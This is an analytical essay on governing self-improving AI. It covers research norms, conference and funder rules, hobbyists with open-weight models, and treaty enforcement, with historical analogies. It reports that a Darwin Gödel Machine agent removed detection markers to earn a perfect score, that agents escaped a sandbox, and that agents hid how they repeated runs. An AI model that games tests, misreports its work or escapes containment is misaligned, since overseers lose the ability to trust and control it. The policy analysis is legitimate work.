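The journalist Antonio Regalado broke the story on 25 November 2018, using documents he had found in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui presented his work at a summit in Hong Kong three days later, to general condemnation, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

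The norm was clear and almost everyone shared it, but those who knew of the violation treated it as something to advise him about privately. He also wanted recognition, so the experiment was bound to come out eventually. A company seeking a commercial lead from self-improving AI would not have that reason to reveal a violation.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating such bacteria (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). The group included Kate Adamala, who gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

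Funders have responded unevenly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, whereas the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million for related work in 2019. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the Asilomar anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium.

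The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a first step towards regulation. None of this is a binding ban. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues noted in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They expect that some scientists may pursue it because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risks. They also warn that the first successful experiment may make containment impossible, so a norm that catches violators only afterwards would be useless.

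Scientists have given up fairly little so far by not building mirror cells, because a mirror cell is probably at least a decade away and nobody sells one. A limit on AI self-improvement would require AI researchers to stop doing something that many of them already do every week.

### Self-improving agents in the open literature

The best-known academic example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI released in May 2025. It begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code. The system tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025)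 reports that after 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of software problems, up from 20 per cent. The language model inside the agent never changed, so the system was far from training its own successor. Zhang and colleagues name such training as a possible next step.

The researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They also set time limits and recorded each change, but no person approved the changes one by one. On a literal reading of the Beijing statement, the experiment crossed its red line on self-improvement.

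A side experiment showed why approval might matter. The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they had never used. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the fault, even though it had been told to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues published this failure in full. They are confident that their own work was safe throughout, but write that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

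Later researchers have copied the precautions. *Hyperagents* (2026), which also lets the system rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself, kept the sandbox and released its logs for others to audit, but it concedes that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems grow more capable. The agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) had no network access and could not alter the host computer's files, but the researchers did no dedicated safety audit of the resulting agents. The field thus has a norm about how to run these experiments, which spread without any regulator, but no comparable norm about whether to run them. The existing norm also relies on sandboxes, and OpenAI's much stronger agents broke out of one in July 2026.

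Research on AI self-improvement is growing very fast. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74 per cent had appeared in 2026, though its sample favours recent work and so exaggerates the growth somewhat. Only 60 papers, under 5 per cent, dealt mainly with theory, limits or safety. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers describe what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test and people audit the outcome.

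Company research is harder to judge, because outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that had found a way to cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by about 1 per cent. The gain is small, but it comes closer to a model helping to build its successor than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Google DeepMind released the results in its own white paper, so conference reviewers could not object before publication.

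### What conferences, funders and review boards ask

Conferences have welcomed this work. PaperNotes' *Darwin Gödel Machine* lists the paper among those at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning. ICLR also hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro in April, sponsored by Tencent and Meta. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers for the workshop. The workshop's organisers wanted to make self-improvement "measurable, reliable, and deployable", and "alignment, security, and safety" was one of six themes in ICLR's call for papers.

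The workshop did have strict rules on other matters. Authors had to disclose their funding and any use of language models, and the organisers refused papers written by AI. The main conference's policies were similar. In a review of that year's process, ICLR (2026) describes two principles from its Code of Ethics: authors must disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the result. These principles protect the honesty of the literature but don't limit what an author may build.

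NeurIPS, another large conference, asks authors whether their work follows its code of ethics and whether they discuss possible harm to society. They may answer that the second question does not apply. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which tests whether AI can find errors in scientific papers, gives that answer because its authors saw no negative impact. They may well be right, but researchers doing riskier work can give the same answer.

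Computer-security conferences demand more. According to *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), two leading security conferences require an ethics section in every paper. One of them, USENIX, expects authors to weigh the harms to everyone affected and explain why they went ahead. All the security venues in the study reserve the right to reject papers that handle ethics inadequately. Machine-learning conferences could adopt the same rules for papers on self-improving systems without waiting for legislation.

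Current university review boards are of little help. Zhang and colleagues said they did not need a board's approval because they had no human subjects. Even when an American board reviews a study, under federal rules it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A university would need a different kind of board, such as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which since 2020 has examined the social risks of some AI projects before the university releases their grant money.

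Public and charitable funders could attach similar conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine received support from Canada's natural sciences research council, the Vector Institute and Schmidt Futures, among others. American policy on research that others could misuse focuses on biology, and no major funder appears to have a rule specifically for self-improving AI.

### The employees' letter and the call to resign

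Belief in the danger is now widespread among prominent researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in the summer of 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urged governments to learn more about automated research and to develop ways to constrain it. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jeff Clune, who is also a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Clune's work on both papers suggests that a researcher can share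 the fear and still consider small, contained experiments acceptable.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It asked for tools to pace development but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

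In 1974, Berg and his colleagues promised to stop certain experiments themselves, which gave other scientists an example to follow, whereas the 2026 signatories made no promise that a colleague could later accuse them of breaking. The signatories also disagreed with one another. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, a Google employee said that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but that having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

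Conitzer saw the same difficulty at the FAR.AI meeting, in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members had different scenarios in mind. Biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, broadly agreed on what might escape, so they could match each kind of experiment to a level of containment.

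Other statements that year also set no rule for scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made oversight of automated AI development a research priority but was presented as a scientific document rather than a policy. In October, some 400 scientists called for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

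On 8 October, Bengio made a more personal appeal in an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", urging those who put safety first to leave frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says that he does not judge those who stay, and that he himself once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

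This call is the nearest thing yet to a norm that requires its followers to give something up, and it targets the supply of trained people, which is what companies most need from universities. But safety researchers are the people most likely to respond. Their departure would barely slow the training of new models, and it would remove the employees most likely to report a violation. The call would slow development more if the engineers who run the training also followed it, or if Bengio's students stopped applying for those jobs.

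### The case against a norm

Many researchers regard automated AI research as ordinary science. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes current systems as bounded loops that operate within objectives and safety rules set by people, and as a measurable path to reliable self-improvement. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without losing control of them. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that several things could slow such growth, including training runs that take months and a shortage of computing power for experiments, though on balance they think an explosion is possible.

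The objection is convincing for most published work. An agent that learns to edit files more precisely threatens no one, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same method could make AI systems safer or easier to understand. But the objection is less convincing as a reason to have no norm at all, because university experiments establish methods that a company can later run with a thousand times the computing power, and the company may not publish the results.

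Defenders of academic freedom add that a profession that punishes unpopular research will sometimes punish good research. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to see the moratorium as a mistake. The feared accidents did not happen, the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years, and gene splicing soon gave diabetics human insulin. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists that their main duty to medical research was to "get out of the way". The law also protects researchers. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, and in a 1990s case about publishing encryption software, an American court held that computer code is a form of speech.

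These arguments are strong against banning a topic or censoring a paper, but weaker against conditions on experiments, which biologists have accepted since 1976 without losing the freedom to choose their questions. A norm aimed only at academics could also push the work into companies, where nobody outside would see it. Field and colleagues' interviewees were split over red lines, but almost all favoured greater transparency, so a disclosure norm would probably win far more support than a prohibition.

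### Levers that academics have not used

Funders are in the best position to act, because they can set conditions before an experiment begins. A grant could require researchers to register any project in which an AI system modifies itself or trains another, name the person who approves each stage, and stop the project if the system tampers with its own tests. In the earlier example, the threat of losing a grant deterred the university group. These conditions would not apply to a professor funded by a private donor or using a company's free computing credits.

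Conferences judge research after it is done. Zhang and colleagues put their code online months before ICLR accepted their paper, so rejecting it would have changed little. A published rule could still influence researchers planning a project they want to present at ICLR. Refusing to publish any such work would be a mistake, because colleagues learn what a group has done from its publications.

Researchers can also refuse to work with an institution. In April 2018 more than 50 researchers, including Bengio, Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over a laboratory it had opened with an arms manufacturer. Within days KAIST's president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott. Nobody has organised anything similar over self-improving AI. Agreement would be harder to reach on that subject,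 since Schmidhuber, who joined the KAIST boycott, has spent decades working on self-improving systems and helped to organise the ICLR workshop.

A postdoctoral researcher who learns that a friend's laboratory is running an unsupervised system also has no recognised body to tell, just as He Jiankui's confidants had none. Conferences or national academies could set one up cheaply, with experts who could distinguish a routine experiment from a dangerous one.

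Companies would feel most of this only indirectly. They can pay for their own research, publish on their own websites and keep their best methods secret. But they also want to recruit students and sponsor workshops, so ICLR could require sponsors to explain how they supervise their automated research. Meta or Tencent might give up sponsorship rather than disclose that information.

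## What reaches a hobbyist with an open-weight model?

A conference's rules for sponsors do not affect a hobbyist who works alone and wants neither a grant nor a publication. The hobbyist's capabilities depend largely on which models companies release for free. In late 2026 the strongest of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which posted the weights on Hugging Face in early November for anyone to run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7 per cent, almost level with the 66.4 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It did much worse at rebuilding whole programs, scoring 31.5 per cent against a commercial rival's 65.0 per cent, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

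Other choices include Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that the French company Mistral released in late October (The Next Web), and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December (The Rundown AI). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. The lag may differ for AI research.

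### What one person can run

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far too much for a home graphics card. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed model needs at least 18 of them, which would cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices.

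Most hobbyists would pay Moonshot to run the model for them, at $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) it reads and $10 per million it writes. An agent that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $250.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is more expensive. A common rule of thumb is that it takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so adjusting all of K3.1 Pro's weights would require about 560 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost $1,400 an hour. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, might need only 24 chips, or $60 an hour. A gaming computer can use LoRA to fine-tune a model with one or two billion parameters.

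Software that lets an agent run such experiments is free. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published a loop called autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training script, runs it and keeps the changes that help. In Karpathy's own run of 126 experiments, a small model's error fell from 0.998 to 0.970, or about 3 per cent. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* reports gains of about 2 per cent with Qwen3-14B as the agent. That open-weight model is small enough to run on one good graphics card, though the experiments ran on rented H100s.

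The software engineer Dan Austin's project ai-trains-ai, released in July 2026, goes further. According to *AI Trains AI* (2026), an analysis of the project, an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6 writes a complete training plan, including the practice data, rewards and settings. Another program follows the plan to train a model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, then tests the trained model on hidden questions. The system uses the test results to adjust the agent's own add-on weights, so the agent gradually learns to write better plans.

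Over 54 rounds, the small models' test scores rose from about 0.04 to between 0.22 and 0.48. The clearest change in the agent's behaviour was that it picked the larger of the two starting models more often, going from 42 per cent of the time early on to 95 per cent later. On a task Austin had kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.399 to 0.545, then fell to 0.492.

Austin's project shows that one person can build a system in which one AI learns to train another, and can have a model write the code, in this case Claude Fable 5. The project is not recursive self-improvement, because Austin chose the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and the small models never take over the agent's job.

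### How much improvement to expect

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the best test of whether an agent can invent something. The research group Epoch AI gave two closed models 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them for a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has acquired most of its abilities. The group judged their work against a method in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

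GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither explained this properly in its write-up. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still fell short of its result.

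Agents do better when the task is to tune something familiar. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models, using a server with eight H200 chips, on a public challenge to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Kimi K3, the open-weight predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached 2,930 steps in 3.6 days, closing 52 per cent of the gap. Fable 5 closed 82 per cent in 8.7 days. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully.

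Kimi K3's run used about 690 chip-hours, which would cost around $1,700 at the assumed rental price. For that money, a hobbyist can expect an agent to tune a small model competently but come up with few new ideas. A hobbyist who cannot check the agent's work may also think it has made progress when it hasn't. In an early version of ai-trains-ai, a programming error disabled a measure that made up 40 per cent of the reward, but the reward curve kept rising.

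Improving a small model also falls far short of advancing the frontier. K3.1 Pro has more than 22,000 times as many parameters as the model in the Prime Intellect challenge, and the company is not confident that the winning tricks would work at a larger scale. OpenRSI, a public project that sets more realistic training tasks for agents, lists runs of 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours. At the assumed rent, each run would cost about $15,000 to $52,000, and a researcher normally needs many runs.

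Like a university group, a hobbyist could still affect the frontier by publishing a method that a large company adopts. Open-weight models are improving, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. If the six-to-seven-month lag applied to research as well, hobbyists would have models roughly as good as the best closed models of October 2026 by spring 2027. A rule for hobbyists is therefore less urgent than one for frontier developers, but the case for it will grow.

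### Few witnesses, no reporting duty, little to seize

Someone working alone has no colleagues who could report a violation. A flatmate or an online friend could tell the police, but probably would not recognise a violation. Whistleblower laws do not help here, because they protect people from their employers.

Some hobbyists will in effect report themselves by publishing their work, because they want recognition. Austin published the code, the results and a frank account of the mistakes. A law that punished people for what they published would mainly discourage them from publishing.

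Reporting duties start far above a hobbyist's budget, and the strictest in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The table shows the cost of renting enough chips to reach each computing threshold listed by Kodama and Chen, using the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip. It also includes two much lower limits from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

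| Operations in one training run | What would apply | Chip-hours | Rent at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring (draft treaty) | 6,900 | $17,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition (draft treaty) | 690,000 | $1.7 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU safety duties | 6.9 million | $17 million |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 | 69 million | $174 million |

Kimi K3's experiments in the Prime Intellect challenge used about 10²¹ operations in total, a tenth of the lowest limit in the table.

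Starting from a powerful model does not change this. SB 53's threshold is based on the computing power the developer itself has used, so someone who fine-tunes K3.1 Pro does not inherit Moonshot's total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only after using more than about a third of the original computing power. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that much computing power would cost about $17 million.

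Lower thresholds would cover ordinary users long before they covered every hobbyist. Even the draft treaty does not restrict training runs below 10²² operations. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site, but ten H200s, which are about as fast as H100s and have more memory, fall under that limit and can hold the compressed K3.1 Pro. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research at any scale and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods, but inspectors would have to know whom to interview.

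Damages do little to deter hobbyists because most don't have enough money or assets to pay them. In 2009, for example, a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs online. The courts eventually reduced the award to $222,000, which she said she could not pay either.

In Europe, a person harmed by a hobbyist's model may have no claim under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would ordinarily cover a hobbyist who posts a self-improved model online for free, though national negligence law would still apply. If a company builds the free model into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects, which gives victims someone who can pay.

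Norms have a little more influence, because many hobbyists belong to a community. The Prime Intellect challenge grew out of a public leaderboard with strict rules of evidence, and its organisers could refuse any entry if no person had reviewed the agent's changes. People who cared about their ranking would comply. But the communities most interested in self-improvement tend to favour it. OpenRSI, whose partners include the University of Washington and Berkeley, wants to keep recursive self-improvement open "so that more people can participate". A hobbyist who never posts anything would not notice a norm for or against self-improvement.

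### The companies in between

Even a hobbyist working alone usually depends on one company that released the weights, another that hosts the files, and a third that rents out the chips. A legislature could place duties on these companies instead of on the hobbyist.

The company that releases the weights has the most influence, but only before release. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training, but the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell only from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. Removing skill at AI research would be harder, because it overlaps with the programming ability that customers want. Users can also restore what a developer has suppressed. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

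Publishing weights is generally legal in the United States and the European Union. SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information, whether or not the weights are open. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither law makes developers responsible for every later use of the weights. Enforcing either law against a Chinese company such as Moonshot raises separate problems.

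Hosting sites have strong legal protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site like Hugging Face is not liable for illegal files that users upload unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly, and governments may not require it to monitor everything. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks most civil claims over what users post, though it is unclear how far this extends to model weights. Section 230 is no defence against federal criminal law. If Congress made it a crime to distribute a certain kind of self-training system, hosting sites would have to remove any such system once they knew they were hosting it.

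Hosting platforms can also act voluntarily. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on an abusive message board. People had made copies by then, which is the usual weakness of removal. Removal works better against a tool that needs regular updates than against a finished set of weights.

Cloud providers could stop an experiment, but they know little about what their customers are running. American law does not generally require them to ask what a domestic customer is training. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The same year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing.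 The governor vetoed it. Neither measure would have detected an experiment that ran on eight chips for four days.

A duty that did cover such small jobs would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 customers a year rent a server of that size for several days, and 100 of them run a forbidden experiment. If a detector caught 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 90 violators and 999 innocent customers. Only about one alert in twelve would be correct, and the provider would have to read customers' private code to find out which.

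A company that runs the model for the customer is better placed to monitor its use, because it handles the instructions. If a hobbyist asks K3.1 Pro to redesign its own training, the request passes through Moonshot's computers when sent through its paid service, but not when sent to a downloaded copy on a rented server. Strict monitoring of paid services would therefore push some users towards running their own copies.

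### The cost to open research

Supporters of open models object that these duties would fall mainly on people who do no harm. A graduate student would have to explain an experiment to a cloud company's compliance office, and a small hosting site might remove anything doubtful because it could not afford a lawyer. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being.

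The objection is stronger here than for frontier developers, because much of the public evidence about self-improvement comes from open work. Prime Intellect published its agents' records and most of what another group would need to repeat the tests. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a start-up that released 15 of its 25 research problems with complete logs. None of the five leading models the start-up tested reached the top level on any problem in 12 hours. Without such projects, legislators would depend on what the large companies chose to disclose.

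The argument is weaker against duties that apply only to the largest releases. Few organisations can train a trillion-parameter model, and those that can are able to pay for a safety assessment before an irreversible release. If limited to such releases, a duty to test what an open-weight model can do unaided in AI research would not apply to the graduate student.

### Booters and music sharers

Police have some experience of deterring scattered offenders online. "Booters" are websites that charge $10 to $20 a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many of their customers are teenagers trying to knock an opponent out of a game. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of attack records to model the usual growth and seasonal pattern of attacks, then measured how far attacks fell below it after police and others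 intervened.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a booter operator (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the site Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, amid other actions (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
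| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Other prominent court cases had no detectable effect. After the Webstresser operation, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police. The forum's closure had the longest-lasting effects, although it involved no prosecution. It followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent.

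The cheapest intervention was a set of search advertisements. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for warnings that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Collier and colleagues called the effect lasting. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, a later study with some of the same researchers, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) say the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. They put the cost of the advertisements at a few thousand pounds.

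Vu and colleagues also studied a much bigger operation, in which the FBI seized 49 web addresses in December 2022 and took down half of the booters then operating. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but for no more than about six weeks. More seizures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, and *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, suggests that these may have deterred customers by making them wonder whether a site belonged to the police.

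The record companies instead sued roughly 35,000 Americans for sharing music online, in a campaign that began in September 2003 and lasted five years. About 35 million American adults had been downloading music when it began, so around one in a thousand was sued, the same chance of punishment that the hobbyist faced in the earlier example. Surveys by the Pew Research Center nevertheless found that the share of internet users who admitted to downloading music fell from 29 to 14 per cent during 2003. It had risen to 18 per cent a few months later, and some people may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it.

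*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) avoided that problem by tracking what more than 2,000 people actually shared. Sharing fell after the legal threats, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones. But plenty of music remained available, because a few people can supply a whole network. The same is true of a self-improving agent. If 99 hobbyists in 100 delete their copies, the remaining one can still repost it.

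Both campaigns targeted activity that outsiders could detect, an advantage that a limit on self-improvement would lack. Booter attacks have victims and leave traces that researchers can count, and music sharers had to show their files to strangers, including the record companies' investigators. Training one model with another on a home computer creates no such victims or traces and doesn't require showing files to strangers. Booter customers also needed a website, a working payment method and often a forum to find the service. After PayPal closed the accounts of one large booter, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. A hobbyist who rents chips depends on similar services, but one who has already downloaded a small model needs only a home computer and electricity.

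Warnings may transfer better than seizures. Many booter customers wrongly believed they were acting legally, and hobbyists could easily make the same mistake about a new limit on self-improvement. Hugging Face could display the rule beside the relevant tools, and cloud providers could show it to anyone who rents a server for AI training. These notices would cost little and barely burden researchers, but they would not stop a determined person who already knows the law.

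## Do these tools work across borders and against governments?

Unlike a hobbyist, a government that breaks a limit may need thousands of people to do it. But it also controls the police those people would report to, the courts that would hear their claims and the border they would have to cross. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, is the strongest historical test of whether insiders can expose such a government. It forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

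### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines, as cover for a large part of its weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Professional norms did little to restrain the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to use the new molecular biology for weapons.

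Many of the 60,000 did not know what they were working on. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe layers of cover stories, in which junior staff heard that the work was civilian and others that it was defensive. Only people with the highest clearance learned the real purpose.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A reporting duty would not have helped, because the state responsible for reporting the accident was hiding it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for more than a decade about whether to believe them.

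Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to reveal the programme. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years, and described a programme perhaps ten times as large as Western agencies had thought. If the workforce was at its peak size throughout that period, there was about one such defector per 870,000 person-years, which is below even Grimes's most cautious estimate of four leaks a year per million people. If only one worker in ten understood the programme's purpose, the rate among those who did was about 11 a year per million. At that rate, a project with as many people as Gemini's full list would have a 1.4 per cent chance of exposure each year.

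Pasechnik's evidence confirmed a suspicion, but it did not end the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where Alibek helped mislead them. Alibek had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too. He toured American sites that December, found no sign of one, and left for the United States in 1992, where he gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik's. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Boris Yeltsin had admitted the violation and ordered an end to the work. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, and the US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme.

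### When a disclosure changes nothing

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, had much better evidence than most whistleblowers. He took nearly 60 photographs inside the plant and gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which published the story in October 1986. Nuclear experts concluded from the material that Israel could have made 100 to 200 warheads. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

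Israel kept its nuclear weapons after Vanunu exposed them. It had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the weapons did not violate it, and no foreign government with enough influence wanted to act on the disclosure. An engineer who revealed a state's self-improving AI today would be in much the same position, since no treaty forbids such AI.

Insiders have achieved more where inspectors were already present. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq had admitted making biological agents only weeks earlier, under pressure from UN inspectors. Fearing what Kamel would tell the inspectors, Iraq handed over a large store of hidden documents and admitted loading the agents into bombs and missile warheads. His defection had consequences that Vanunu's photographs did not, because the inspectors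 could check what he said and Iraq wanted relief from sanctions.

### Three designs for a treaty

Three proposals try to give insiders a route that their own government cannot easily close. The broadest is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which limits chips and training runs. Article VIII also restricts research, because developers could otherwise keep improving AI through better algorithms while staying under the computing limits. It covers research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, which would include most serious work on self-improvement. The aim is to halt progress before AI systems can automate AI research.

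Chip monitoring cannot detect an idea, so inspectors would rely on interviews and on whistleblowers, whom Article X protects. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each would keep gathering its own intelligence on the other. Penalties range from visa bans and sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project.

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover every country because they expect one with fewer members to fail quickly. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that better AI or new ways of developing it could weaken the treaty.

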